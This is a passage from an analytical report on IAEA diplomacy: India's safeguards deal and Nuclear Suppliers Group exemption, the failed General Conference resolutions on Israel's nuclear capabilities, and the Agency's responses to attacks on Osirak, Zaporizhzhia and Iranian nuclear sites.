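| Board can act if the Agency is merely unable to verify | Yes, under paragraph 19 | No equivalent clause |
| After a finding of non-compliance | The Board must report it | The Board makes "such reports as it deems appropriate" |
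| Duration | As long as the state belongs to the treaty | Until safeguards end on every item, or both sides agree to end it |

India accepted one stricter condition than the weapon states did. The United States can take a facility off its list by giving notice, but India can end safeguards on a listed facility only after it and the Agency jointly determine that the facility is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

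The preamble casts some doubt on this. It records that India accepted safeguards on the basis of reliable access to foreign fuel, including support for a strategic reserve. If foreign supplies are disrupted, India "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation" of its civilian reactors, but the agreement does not define these measures.

Some measures would be harmless, such as drawing on India's reserve, buying fuel elsewhere, or loading Indian uranium into a listed reactor, where the resulting plutonium would come under safeguards. The worry is that India might withdraw an Indian-built reactor from inspection and run it on domestic uranium. The text gives little support for a right to do this, because the joint decision is the agreement's only specific procedure for releasing a listed facility, and a preamble does not normally override a specific clause. But the Government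 of India has told parliament that the agreement has "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards on a facility, without saying which provisions it meant. No major supplier has cut India off since 2008, so nobody has had to settle the question.

India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, adds little because it mainly covers information about exports and omits the wider access that inspectors get under the model protocol.

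### How the holdouts gave way

The last step needed the consent of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At the group's August 2008 meeting, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected to the American draft, and the meeting ended without a decision. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2008) published the six countries' joint opening statement in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*.

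The American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, then protested to the six countries' envoys that Washington was shocked and India felt betrayed, according to Dawn. When the group met again on 4 September, Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone. Pacific Forum, an American research institute, wrote that Bush reportedly intervened before the meeting's third day.

On 5 September, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on testing and negotiate an Additional Protocol. Neither promise was new, but the holdouts now had a fresh statement to cite. They still wanted trade to end automatically after a test. Varadarajan (2008) reported that France and Russia opposed this as firmly as India did, because they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them. Norway, the Netherlands and others proposed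 mentioning the Indian statement in the exemption instead.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. According to Business Standard, China also raised objections late in the talks and then left the discussions, which Indian leaders thought had weakened the other three. The group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent" by the Americans.

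| What the six wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Automatic end to trade after an Indian test | An exemption "based on" India's commitments, with consultations if a member thinks they are needed |
| No sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology | A reference to the group's existing call for restraint |
| Regular reviews of India's conduct | Regular reports on certain transfers to India |

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the exemption, but the first concession is weak. The group decides by consensus, so a single supplier could block a cut-off after a test. New Zealand said it would expect the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, pointed out that Indian officials believed they had secured fuel supplies that would soften the consequences of a test, while the suppliers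 believed they could isolate India again.

The six holdouts did better on sensitive technology. According to Varadarajan, they received assurances during the talks that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. In 2011 the group made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for such sales, which gave the six most of what they had wanted on this point.

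Congress approved the American trade agreement with India less than four weeks after the exemption, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

### Were the votes on Iran part of the price?

Soon after the Board's vote in September 2005, Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, told a committee that India had sided with Washington because it valued the relationship more than accommodating "the Ayatollahs in Tehran". He said other countries should expect more "quid pro quo" in American foreign policy. India denied such a link, saying that "nothing could be further from the truth". *India, Iran and the Congressional hearings on the Indo-U.S. nuclear deal* (Varadarajan, 2005) quotes both Lantos and the Indian reply.

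Mulford was more explicit before the second vote. In January 2006 he said the nuclear deal could collapse if India did not vote against Iran, as Dawn's *India pressed to vote against Iran* (2006) reported. India's foreign secretary summoned him and called the remark inappropriate. Mulford expressed regret, and India insisted it would judge the case on its merits, according to the government's account to the Parliament of India. India voted for the referral nine days after that meeting.

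Stephen Rademaker, who had left the State Department at the end of 2006, said in a talk in New Delhi the following February, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced," according to Varadarajan (2007). In an interview reproduced by Varadarajan, Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador to India, denied any coercion and said Rademaker had been misquoted. Both men were working at the time for a lobbying firm that the Indian government employed. That gave Blackwill a commercial reason to deny the story, and Rademaker had no obvious reason to invent it.

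India had its own reasons to oppose Iran's programme. Iran had bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan, and India did not want another nuclear-armed state in the region. India's February 2006 vote against Iran is also weak evidence of American pressure, since Russia and China voted the same way. Its September 2005 vote is stronger evidence, because most other members of the Non-Aligned Movement on the Board abstained. India voted against Iran again in November 2009, after it had secured the deal, but abstained in June 2022.

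American officials clearly pressured India, and India knew that the deal was at risk. This does not prove that India would otherwise have abstained in 2005, although abstaining would have been easier, given its ties to Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement.

### What inspectors gained

India kept its promise to list 14 reactors, adding the fourteenth on 12 December 2014, less than three weeks before the deadline. By August 2020 the list had 29 entries, made up of 20 power reactors and nine fuel plants and stores, according to a count from the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). The IAEA published another addition in January 2023, so the total is now at least 30.

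Some of the listed reactors have closed or are still under construction. India had 24 operating reactors in August 2026, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). Inspectors cover 16 of them, and the separation plan left out the other eight.

Supporters of the deal also point to India's record as an exporter. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called its non-proliferation credentials "impeccable". That praise is too generous given the Canadian reactor, but India has not spread weapons technology as Khan's network did from Pakistan. ElBaradei, then Director General, backed the deal as a way to bring India closer to the international system.

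The extra inspections do not limit India's arsenal, and imported fuel may have made the arsenal easier to enlarge. Before 2008, power stations and the weapons programme competed for the same domestic uranium. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, argued in 2005 that India should classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save its own for making weapons-grade plutonium.

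Outside estimates of India's arsenal have risen from 60 or 70 warheads around the time of the deal to about 180 in 2025. It is unclear how much imported fuel contributed to this growth. India makes most of its weapons plutonium in one research reactor, Dhruva, which needs only a small fraction of the uranium that the power stations use. Without imports, the uranium shortage would probably have hurt electricity production first. But India might eventually have had to choose between using its uranium for electricity and using it for bombs, and imports removed that choice.

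The breeder programme could matter more. India's first large breeder, at Kalpakkam, started a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Explained* (2026). The physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana calculated in 2007 that it could produce up to 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, more than 17 significant quantities. India presents it as a civilian power project and has not announced any military use. But inspectors cannot check that the reactor is used only for this purpose, which is why the Belfer Center paper *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* treats "civilian unsafeguarded" plants as a separate category.

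Other critics objected to the precedent. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said the exemption violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is hard to show from the text, because Article III requires safeguards only on what a member exports, and the exemption preserves those safeguards. The treaty's members had, however, agreed in 1995 that new customers should accept comprehensive safeguards and make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption let India trade while keeping its bombs and leaving many plants closed to inspectors, whereas South Africa had dismantled its bombs and opened all its plants before it could trade freely.

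### Pakistan's reactors and India's application

Pakistan asked for similar treatment, but the United States refused, citing the Khan network. China, however, kept supplying Pakistan with reactors. When it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one at Chashma and had just signed a contract for a second. After India's exemption, it supplied two more at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi. Construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

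China says that its reactor sales to Pakistan are covered by an agreement that predates its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and others disputed this, but the group could not act against China without China's consent. Given its long partnership with Pakistan, China might well have sold the reactors even without India's exemption, but the exemption made it harder for Washington to object on principle, and China could avoid asking for an exemption of its own. All six of Pakistan's operating power reactors are under safeguards, a higher proportion than India's, although Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in separate military reactors that inspectors never visit.

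India applied to join the suppliers' group in May 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied a few days later. China insisted that the group first agree on how to treat applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the group decides by consensus, China has been able to keep India out for ten years. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could have used the same rule to block India's exemption in 2008, but they gave way on the third day of the meeting. India can already import reactors and fuel under that exemption, so membership would mainly give it a say in future rules, including the power to keep Pakistan out.

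## Why have most resolutions on Israel's nuclear capabilities failed?

Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outside estimates usually put its arsenal at about 90 warheads. Arab governments have repeatedly asked the General Conference to call on Israel, by name, to join the treaty and open all its nuclear plants to inspection. The Conference did so in 2009 by a margin of four votes, but rejected similar resolutions in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2015.

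### An agreement that leaves out Dimona

Israel is a member of the IAEA but belongs to no regional group, so it cannot stand for an elected seat on the Board. Its item-specific safeguards agreement has been in force since 4 April 1975, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Inspectors visit a small US-supplied research reactor at Soreq but have no right to enter the reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Israel built the Dimona reactor with French help and is thought to have made the plutonium for its weapons there.

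Israel's safeguards agreement does not cover Dimona, so secret plutonium production there would not in itself breach it. Arab governments therefore take their complaint to the General Conference, even though its resolutions are not binding. In the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2010), Lebanon's delegate said the Board had discussed Israel twice in the year after the 2009 resolution. However, the Board had no breach to vote on.

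Four of the six states the Board has found in non-compliance are in the Middle East: Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria. All four had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is the only state in the region thought to have built nuclear weapons, yet the Board has made no such finding against it, because Israel never joined the treaty and so never promised not to build them.

### Yearly resolutions, then a pause

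After Israel raided an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council called on Israel in Resolution 487 to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards. By the late 1980s, the IAEA General Conference was passing a yearly resolution called "Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat". The IAEA lists one each for 1988, 1989 and 1990. In the 1988 resolution, the Conference asked the Director General to study how safeguards could work across the whole region.

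In 1991 the Conference adopted its first resolution on safeguards in the Middle East as a whole. Arab–Israeli peace talks opened in Madrid that October, and the yearly resolutions on Israel ended in 1992. In the 2010 debate, an Israeli delegate recalled that the regional text had passed by consensus for 14 years, until 2005, according to the IAEA record.

Arab governments later tried again to pass a resolution on Israel alone, but Canada's delegate noted in 2009 that the Conference had been unwilling to act on one for several years. A resolution passed that year, the first in almost two decades. *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA* (Davenport) and *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short* (Nurja and Crail) both describe it as the first to pass, but there were earlier ones.

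### One narrow win and four defeats

On 18 September 2009 Canada moved to adjourn the debate, which would have ended the matter for that session without a vote on the text. The motion failed by 53 votes to 45. Sweden then asked for a pause so that European Union members could consult, but the request failed on a tie, 49 to 49. The resolution passed minutes later. The roll-calls in the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) show that the same 45 states backed the adjournment and voted against the resolution. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru opposed the adjournment but abstained on the text.

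| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Rejected |

The figures for 2009, 2013 and 2015 come from official records. Those for 2013 are from the IAEA (2013), and those for 2015 are from the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2016). VOA and NDTV reported the totals for 2010 and 2014.

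No government switched from yes to no between the 2009 and 2015 roll-call votes. Of the 49 countries that voted yes in 2009, eleven abstained in 2015, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Serbia, Singapore and Thailand, and two did not vote. Seven new supporters, including Turkey and Bolivia, made up for about half of those thirteen lost votes.

The opponents kept all 45 of their votes and added 16. Five of the new votes came from Latin America and the Caribbean, five from the Pacific, four from Africa and two from very small European states. Of these 16 governments, only Kenya and Uruguay had taken part in the 2009 vote, and both had abstained. The sponsors lost because earlier supporters abstained while their opponents gained votes, mostly from governments that had not taken part in 2009.

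The Non-Aligned Movement spoke in favour of the Arab initiative, but this did not bind its members to vote for it. Kenya, Rwanda and Panama, all members, voted no in 2015.

European votes decided the outcome. Every member of the European Union voted against the resolution in 2010, 2013 and 2015. If they had all abstained and no other votes had changed, it would have passed each time, by 43 votes to 33 in 2015. Among the five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution in 2009, 2013 and 2015, while China and Russia voted for it.

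### A double standard?

The sponsors argue that the treaty loses credibility when its strongest supporters excuse the one state in the region that refuses to join. Every Arab state has joined and promised to accept full inspection. When opponents complain that the resolution singles Israel out, the Arab Group replies that Israel has singled itself out. Iran, which votes with the group on this question, offered in 2009 to pay for a mission to establish whether Israel had nuclear weapons.

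Israel argues that it has violated no treaty and that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would not make it safer. In 2010 its delegate pointed to four recognised cases of Middle Eastern states violating the NPT while party to it. He also stressed that Israel is small, within range of tens of thousands of rockets and missiles, and surrounded by adversaries, some of which call for its destruction. Israel says it supports a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction as a long-term goal, but wants recognition, peaceful relations and trust first. Egypt disagrees with this order because it doubts that peace could last while one side kept nuclear weapons.

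Both positions are consistent and suit the governments that hold them. Israel's conditions let it keep its weapons as long as the region remains hostile. Several supporters of the resolution had broken their own safeguards agreements. Syria was demanding that Israel open Dimona while refusing to let inspectors return to suspected sites in Syria. Pakistan has voted for Israel to join a treaty that Pakistan has never joined.

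Western governments mostly say they agree with the aim but object to naming one country, and their votes support the first claim. On the day they defeated the 2015 resolution, the Conference adopted Egypt's text on the whole region by 126 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. One paragraph called on all states in the region to join the treaty. Only Israel voted against that paragraph, and the United States abstained. Every other state in the region had already joined, so European governments had in effect asked Israel to join without naming it.

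The objection to naming Israel is harder to accept. In May 2010 the treaty's members, including the United States and the European states, agreed on a conference document that recalled the importance of Israel's accession. Four months later the United States and the European states voted against a resolution in Vienna, partly because it named Israel. They also sponsor a yearly resolution that names North Korea. In 2009, according to an American cable published by WikiLeaks (2009), the Arab Group retaliated by proposing to add a passage on universal membership of the treaty to that resolution, and withdrew the proposal only under pressure from Russia and China.

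North Korea had broken an agreement, which is a good reason to treat it more severely than Israel. India and Pakistan are a fairer comparison, and the Arab Group does not propose a yearly resolution about either. Israel can reasonably say that the group has singled it out, but the group's members are within range of Israel's weapons.

### Talks on a nuclear-free Middle East

Western states also objected that the resolution would damage talks about a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The treaty's members endorsed this goal in 1995. In May 2010 they agreed to hold a conference on it in 2012, with the United States, Britain and Russia among the organisers.

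Some governments took this objection seriously. Singapore and Mongolia voted for the resolution in 2009 but abstained in 2010, and both gave the planned conference as a reason. Thailand made the same switch and referred to the newly restarted Israeli–Palestinian talks.

Oman, speaking for the Arab states in 2013, said they had submitted no resolution in 2011 or 2012 so that nobody could use one as an excuse for postponing the conference. The conference still did not take place. Its Finnish organiser, Jaakko Laajava, held five rounds of preparatory talks between October 2013 and June 2014. Israel attended all five, while Iran and Syria stayed away, according to Israel. Israel wanted the conference to cover regional security broadly, and accused the Arab states of wanting to discuss only its nuclear capabilities. In May 2015 the treaty's five-yearly review conference also failed, mainly over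 the same question.

The resolutions are therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle to the conference. Eight months after the 2009 resolution passed, the treaty's members agreed to hold the conference, and it still had not taken place after two years without a resolution. The sponsors were also wrong to hope that a resolution would change Israel's position. Immediately after the 2009 vote, Israel's delegate said that his country would not co-operate with the resolution in any way.

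After 2015 the Arab states stopped asking for votes on resolutions about Israel's nuclear capabilities. An Arab League official told Reuters in 2016 that they would wait for the results of a change in strategy, according to Surkes in The Times of Israel. In 2025, just after Kuwait requested the agenda item again for the Arab states, Israel wrote to the Agency that the subject had been on the agenda for the past nine years but that nobody had submitted a draft resolution, according to a document the IAEA circulated. There seems to have been no vote in September 2025 or September 2026 either.

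Egypt's regional resolution still passes easily, with 120 votes in favour in 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt's resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). Since November 2019, the United Nations has held its own conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, with the Agency as an observer. The Agency's work towards the zone has hardly advanced. In 1991 the General Conference asked the Director General to prepare a model safeguards agreement for the region, and in 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi was still looking for enough common ground to develop one.

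### Lobbying before the votes

The United States and the European Union tried to prevent the votes as well as win them. In August 2009 Sweden's foreign minister wrote to the Arab League on behalf of all the EU's foreign ministers, objecting to singling out one country. Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote to the League about the resolutions of 2010 and 2013.

In 2010 the United States sent Gary Samore, President Barack Obama's chief nuclear adviser, to persuade Arab governments to drop their draft resolution, Space Daily reported. Obama also asked them to withdraw it, according to an Israeli statement in J-Wire's *From the Embassy* (2010). They refused, and the United States urged other governments to vote no. Sudan, speaking for the Arab Group, later complained of unprecedented pressure.

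Israel ran its own campaign against the 2015 resolution. It tried to persuade Egypt not to go ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* (2015), and sent diplomats to several countries to win votes, JTA reported. *PMO statement on results of the IAEA vote* (2015), from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, credited a "combined national effort" that had lasted several weeks. The 16 additional no votes suggest that such lobbying helped over the years, although the records do not show what persuaded each government.

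Oman's delegate said that countries opposing the 2015 resolution had given in to "pressure and blackmail", but offered no example. New Zealand said it voted against the resolution because it had received the final version too late to consider the changes, although it agreed with much of the text. It said it would seriously consider voting in favour in 2016, but the sponsors did not put a resolution to a vote that year.

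### Law or powerful friends?

Israel faces no compliance case mainly because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty and are equally safe from a finding over their weapons programmes. A government can benefit from staying outside even without American protection. Pakistan's main nuclear partner is China, and the United States refused it the trade exemption that India received.

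The one possible legal basis for referring Israel to the Security Council is Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which allows a report without a breach. But it applies only to questions that arise from the Agency's own activities, and the Agency has none at Dimona. A referral would therefore be legally doubtful, and an American veto would almost certainly stop the Council from acting on it.

The resolutions failed in the General Conference because Israel's allies and a growing number of other governments chose to vote against a request that many of them supported when it did not mention Israel. The law cannot explain these votes, since nothing in the Statute stops the Conference from asking a member to join a treaty, and the Conference did so in 2009. India has abstained on the ground that the resolution contains "elements extraneous to the Agency", but the call for full safeguards concerns the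 Agency's central work.

This protection has spared Israel some embarrassment, but a resolution could not have sent inspectors to Dimona anyway. American policy outside the Agency has mattered more. In the 1970s the United States used its influence to stop South Korea from developing nuclear weapons, but it took the opposite course with Israel. Declassified papers indicate that in 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would keep its weapons undeclared and untested, and that Washington would stop pressing it to join the treaty.

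## What does the Agency do when a member attacks nuclear sites?

The Agency went furthest against Israel, in 1981 and 1982, and even then Israel lost very little. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft had destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. The Agency did less when Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine in March 2022, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and when more sites came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

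| | Osirak, 1981 | Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Iranian sites, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Israel | Russia | Israel and the United States |
| Target | Research reactor | Power station with six reactors | Enrichment plants and other sites |
| Director General | Called it an attack on safeguards too | Asked for restraint and sent experts | Said such sites must never be attacked, but did not condemn the attackers |
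| Board | Condemned Israel within five days | Seven resolutions on Ukraine | No resolution condemning the strikes |
| General Conference | Ended aid, later rejected Israel's credentials | Told Russia to leave | Iran withdrew a draft ban in 2025 |
| Attacker's loss | A small aid programme and the last hour of one conference | No membership rights | No membership rights |

### What the Statute allows

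The Statute does not mention armed attacks. Its penalties for non-compliance apply to states that break a safeguards agreement, and a government can bomb another country's reactor without breaking its own agreement. The Statute does not provide for expulsion either. Under Article XIX.B, the General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the member has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it.

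After the Osirak raid, governments disagreed about whether bombing a reactor met that test. The United States argued that the raid violated no specific article and that a single act could not be persistent, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982). Syria replied that the violation was persistent because Israel's prime minister had threatened to destroy any other Arab nuclear facilities.

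I find the American reading more convincing for a single raid. It would be much less convincing for Russia's occupation of Zaporizhzhia, now in its fifth year, or for repeated strikes on Iran. The Conference resolved in 1985 and 1990 that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear site violates the Statute. Those resolutions are not binding, but they make it harder to argue that the Statute has no bearing on such attacks.

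For a permanent member of the Security Council, the legal test matters less than the votes. Such a member needs only a third of the votes in the Conference to avoid suspension, and it can veto sanctions in the Council. Ending technical assistance would hardly hurt the United States or Russia, which are mainly donors. The Board could refuse to renew a designated seat, as it did with South Africa in 1977, but it has never done this to a permanent member.

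### The raid on Osirak

Sigvard Eklund, the Director General, defended his inspectors before the Security Council on 19 June 1981. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), he said they had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in January, including about 12 kilograms of uranium in fuel for the French reactors. To make a large amount of plutonium, perhaps 8 kilograms a year, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with natural or depleted uranium, which inspectors would have seen. Israel claimed to have destroyed a hidden laboratory under the reactor, but Eklund said the room held machinery for the control rods and inspectors knew it well. He concluded that "it is the Agency's safeguards system that has also been attacked".

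His assurance about plutonium was weaker than his assurance about fuel, because inspectors had not visited for five months and could see the extra uranium only if it was there during a visit. But Osirak had not yet started up, so it had made no plutonium.

Israel's delegate told the General Conference that his government had acted only when it was certain that Iraq was about to produce nuclear bombs, mainly for use against Israel. Sweden answered that building a research reactor was not an imminent armed attack, and that Israel's argument would extend the right of self-defence almost without limit. The secret programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 partly supported Israel's distrust of inspections, although Iraq began most of that work after the raid.

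On 12 June 1981, the Board condemned Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear research centre. It recommended that the Conference end technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights, according to the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre and Its Implications* (1981). In *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981), adopted a week later, the UN Security Council also condemned Israel and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution after making clear that it would not accept anything that harmed Israel's basic interests.

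Iraq wanted the Conference to expel Israel that September. Most of its supporters preferred suspension, and at first they seemed likely to get it. The US State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a confidential report written that December, describes weeks of American lobbying to assemble a "blocking third". Washington needed the votes of Latin American governments, several of which were close to abstaining. The US warned that it would leave the conference and reassess its participation in the Agency if members suspended Israel, and enough governments changed their minds to prevent the suspension.

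Iraq's side then agreed to postpone the question for a year. The Conference voted 51 to eight, with 27 abstentions, to end technical assistance to Israel. The programme was worth about $145,000 in 1980. Western European governments abstained because they objected to the threat of suspension, but their own draft would also have temporarily stopped new assistance.

### A tie, a late vote and a walkout

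Suspension came up again on 24 September 1982, days after the massacre of Palestinians in refugee camps in Beirut. The vote was 43 to 27 in favour, with 16 abstentions, but suspension required 47 votes, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983). It would have passed if six of the 27 opponents had abstained.

That afternoon Iraq tried a route that needed only a simple majority. It asked the Conference to reject the credentials of Israel's delegates, the papers that entitle them to represent their country, as it had done with South Africa's. The move succeeded narrowly, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983). The first vote was a 40–40 tie, so the proposal failed. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The Agency's legal director advised that the vote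 should count, and the conference president accepted it. The United States appealed the ruling and lost by 37 votes to 40. The Conference then approved the amended credentials report by 41 votes to 39.

The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. Britain and Italy objected mainly to the procedure, while the United States said the Agency had become unacceptably political. France stayed but said counting a vote after the result had been announced was unprecedented.

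The opponents had a good legal argument. Nobody claimed that Israel's credentials were defective, and rejecting them excluded Israel without the two-thirds majority that suspension requires. But the United States had also threatened to leave if members suspended Israel by the proper majority, so its objection was not only about procedure.

The vote had little practical effect, since the conference was nearly over and Israel remained a member. The American response mattered more. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* reported that Washington had suspended its participation and payments, and five months later owed $14.5 million. Congress would release $10 million only if the Board certified that Israel could participate fully. Delay also threatened American research on better inspection methods, and the State Department concluded that the Agency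 was worth rejoining. The United States returned in 1983. When members challenged Israel's credentials again that year, the United States again threatened to leave.

Israel had no Board seat to lose, since it has never held one, as INSS's *The IAEA and Israel* points out.

### Russia at Zaporizhzhia

The Board passed its first resolution on Ukraine on 3 March 2022, the day before Russian troops captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power station. The table lists five of the seven votes held by March 2026.

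| Date | Main point | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Russia must stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| September 2022 | Russia must end its occupation of the plant | 26 | 2 | 7 |
| November 2022 | Russia must withdraw immediately | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| March 2024 | Ukraine must regain control of the plant | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| March 2026 | Attacks on the plants' outside power supply are a direct threat | 20 | 4 | 10 |

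The Board votes in private, so most of these totals come from diplomats. BusinessLIVE's *SA abstains in IAEA vote on resolution* (2022) gives the September 2022 result, and Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022) gives the November result. Russia and China voted no each time. India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam abstained in all three votes of 2022. Support had fallen by 2024, although the Board's elected members had also changed. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, some governments that usually abstain, including Brazil and South Africa, supported one of the two resolutions missing from the table, which concerned attacks on the power grid.

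The Kyiv Independent's *US joins Russia, China in opposing IAEA resolution condemning attacks* reported that in March 2026 the United States voted no for the first time, joining Russia, China and Niger. The Financial Express' *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid* reported that the text was milder than earlier ones and that President Donald Trump was pressing Ukraine for a quick peace deal. His push for a deal is probably the main reason for the US vote. But the vote also came five days into the new war with Iran, which gave Washington another reason to avoid a precedent on attacks that endanger nuclear plants.

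Russia claims the plant as its own property and blames Ukraine for shelling it. Its mission called the November 2022 resolution unprofessional and beyond the Agency's mandate, according to Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw* (2022). The Board has no power to order an army out of a power station, but it can make requests, and it has a legitimate interest in the plant because the nuclear material there is under Ukraine's safeguards agreement.

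The Agency's most useful response has been its presence at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Grossi led a team across the front line in September 2022, and Agency experts have worked there in rotation since. They have reported mines, drone damage, losses of outside power and rooms the Russians would not let them enter. They generally do not say who fired on the plant. At the Security Council in May 2023, Grossi asked both sides not to attack the plant and to keep heavy weapons out of it.

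The Agency's experts at Zaporizhzhia need Russia's consent to stay, which is a practical reason not to push Russia out of the Agency. Moscow has thanked Grossi for stationing them there, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia* (2024). Their reports give governments independent information about a plant that Ukraine cannot reach, but they cannot make Russia return the plant.

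Russia has kept its Board seat throughout. The seat is designated, so Russia did not face an election like those in which members voted it off the governing councils of the UN's civil aviation agency in 2022 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2023. In September 2025, the General Conference demanded that Russia return the plant, in a resolution that 62 states supported (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy's *IAEA General Conference adopted a resolution demanding the immediate de-occupation* (2025)). Those states made up only about a third of the Agency's members.

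### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Grossi said nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, and recalled the Conference's resolutions of 1985 and 1990. He also warned the Security Council that a strike on the Bushehr power station could release a great deal of radioactivity.

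Unlike the Board in 1981, he did not condemn the attackers. In September 2026, Iran's mission urged him to call on Israel and the United States to stop their "unlawful attacks", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Israel said it had to act because Iran was getting close to a bomb and threatened its existence. The United States told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Grossi said during the fighting that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Eklund had given a similar assurance about Iraq, but Iran's record was worse than Iraq's and it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium. That made Israel's fears more understandable, though it did not show that an Iranian attack was imminent.

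The Board held emergency meetings on 16 and 23 June but passed no resolution on the strikes. Iran's supporters did not have enough votes to condemn Israel and the United States. The 19 governments that had supported the finding of non-compliance could have outvoted all those that had opposed it or abstained.

The Board has since passed three resolutions about Iran's failure to account for its uranium and to admit inspectors. In June 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany said Iran's actions "threaten the very integrity of the global nuclear safeguards regime" (JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*). The Security Council used much the same language in 1981 about the bombing of Osirak. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, called the June resolution an "inversion of accountability" because the attacks had interrupted inspections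 (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*).

Iran still has to account for its nuclear material, regardless of who bombed the plants. But the Board could have demanded that accounting and condemned the strikes in the same resolution. Condemning an attack on a safeguarded site was easier in 1981 because the United States was only an ally of the attacker, Israel.

The same newspaper reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in a letter whether the Agency was again providing political cover for attacks. He wrote that American and Israeli strikes had followed the June 2025 finding within 24 hours. Only Israel attacked that quickly, and the timing does not prove that the Board's members meant to help Israel.

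### Would a ban work?

In September 2025 Iran, with Russia, China and a few other countries, proposed that the General Conference prohibit attacks and threats of attack against safeguarded nuclear sites. Western diplomats told reporters that the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the Agency if the resolution passed. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote and said it would defer the matter to the 2026 conference. At that conference, held in September, Iran called for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran resubmitted its draft.

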